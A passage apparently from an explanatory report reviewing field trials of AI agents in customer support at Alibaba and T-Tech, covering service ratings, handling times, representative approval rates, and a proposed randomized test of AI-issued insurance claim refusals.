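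Alibaba's AI agent replaced people for standard requests, under supervision. Customers with these requests got faster service, but their ratings fell by 0.41 points, including ratings for the chats that representatives took over. Repeat contacts rose by 2.3 percentage points. This could be due to chance, although a second analysis by the hour instead of the day found a statistically significant rise. Ratings rose by 0.09 points for the harder problems that representatives handled entirely themselves, apparently because the representatives had more attention to spare.

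The evidence on **resolving** is encouraging but narrower. In *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows*, Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues (2026) tested another T-Tech system, which can fill in forms and complete procedures as well as write to customers. A second model estimates how likely a representative is to accept each important action, and a person takes over if the estimate is too low.

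The system cut representatives' working time per customer from 227 to 139 seconds compared with service by people alone. Graders who didn't know how a case had been handled found no significant difference in correctness. In a separate trial, letting the system finish cases without a representative's final confirmation cut the time from 188 to 150 seconds, also with no significant change in correctness. Of these trials, this one comes closest to comparing prior approval with autonomy, and its results are evidence against requiring a person to confirm every routine case. But the system tested hands cases to a person when it is unsure, and T-Tech counts a case as automated if the customer never replies.

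T-Tech had more trouble with messages than with procedures. When representatives still had to approve the important steps, they accepted 87% of the system's proposed clicks but only 51% of its messages. Part of that difference is taste, since 37% of all rejections came from personal preference or optional steps. Still, an AI that can complete a company's forms may not be ready to write to its customers.

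None of these trials reports how much of the money owed to customers they actually received, and none examines refusals separately. An insurer could test refusals by taking the claims its AI would refuse and randomly assigning half to receive the AI's refusal and half to be decided by a representative. Experts would then review every decision without knowing who made it, and correct any mistakes. The insurer could compare how many valid claims the AI and the representatives had each refused, and how many of the wrongly refused households had complained before the experts reached their file.
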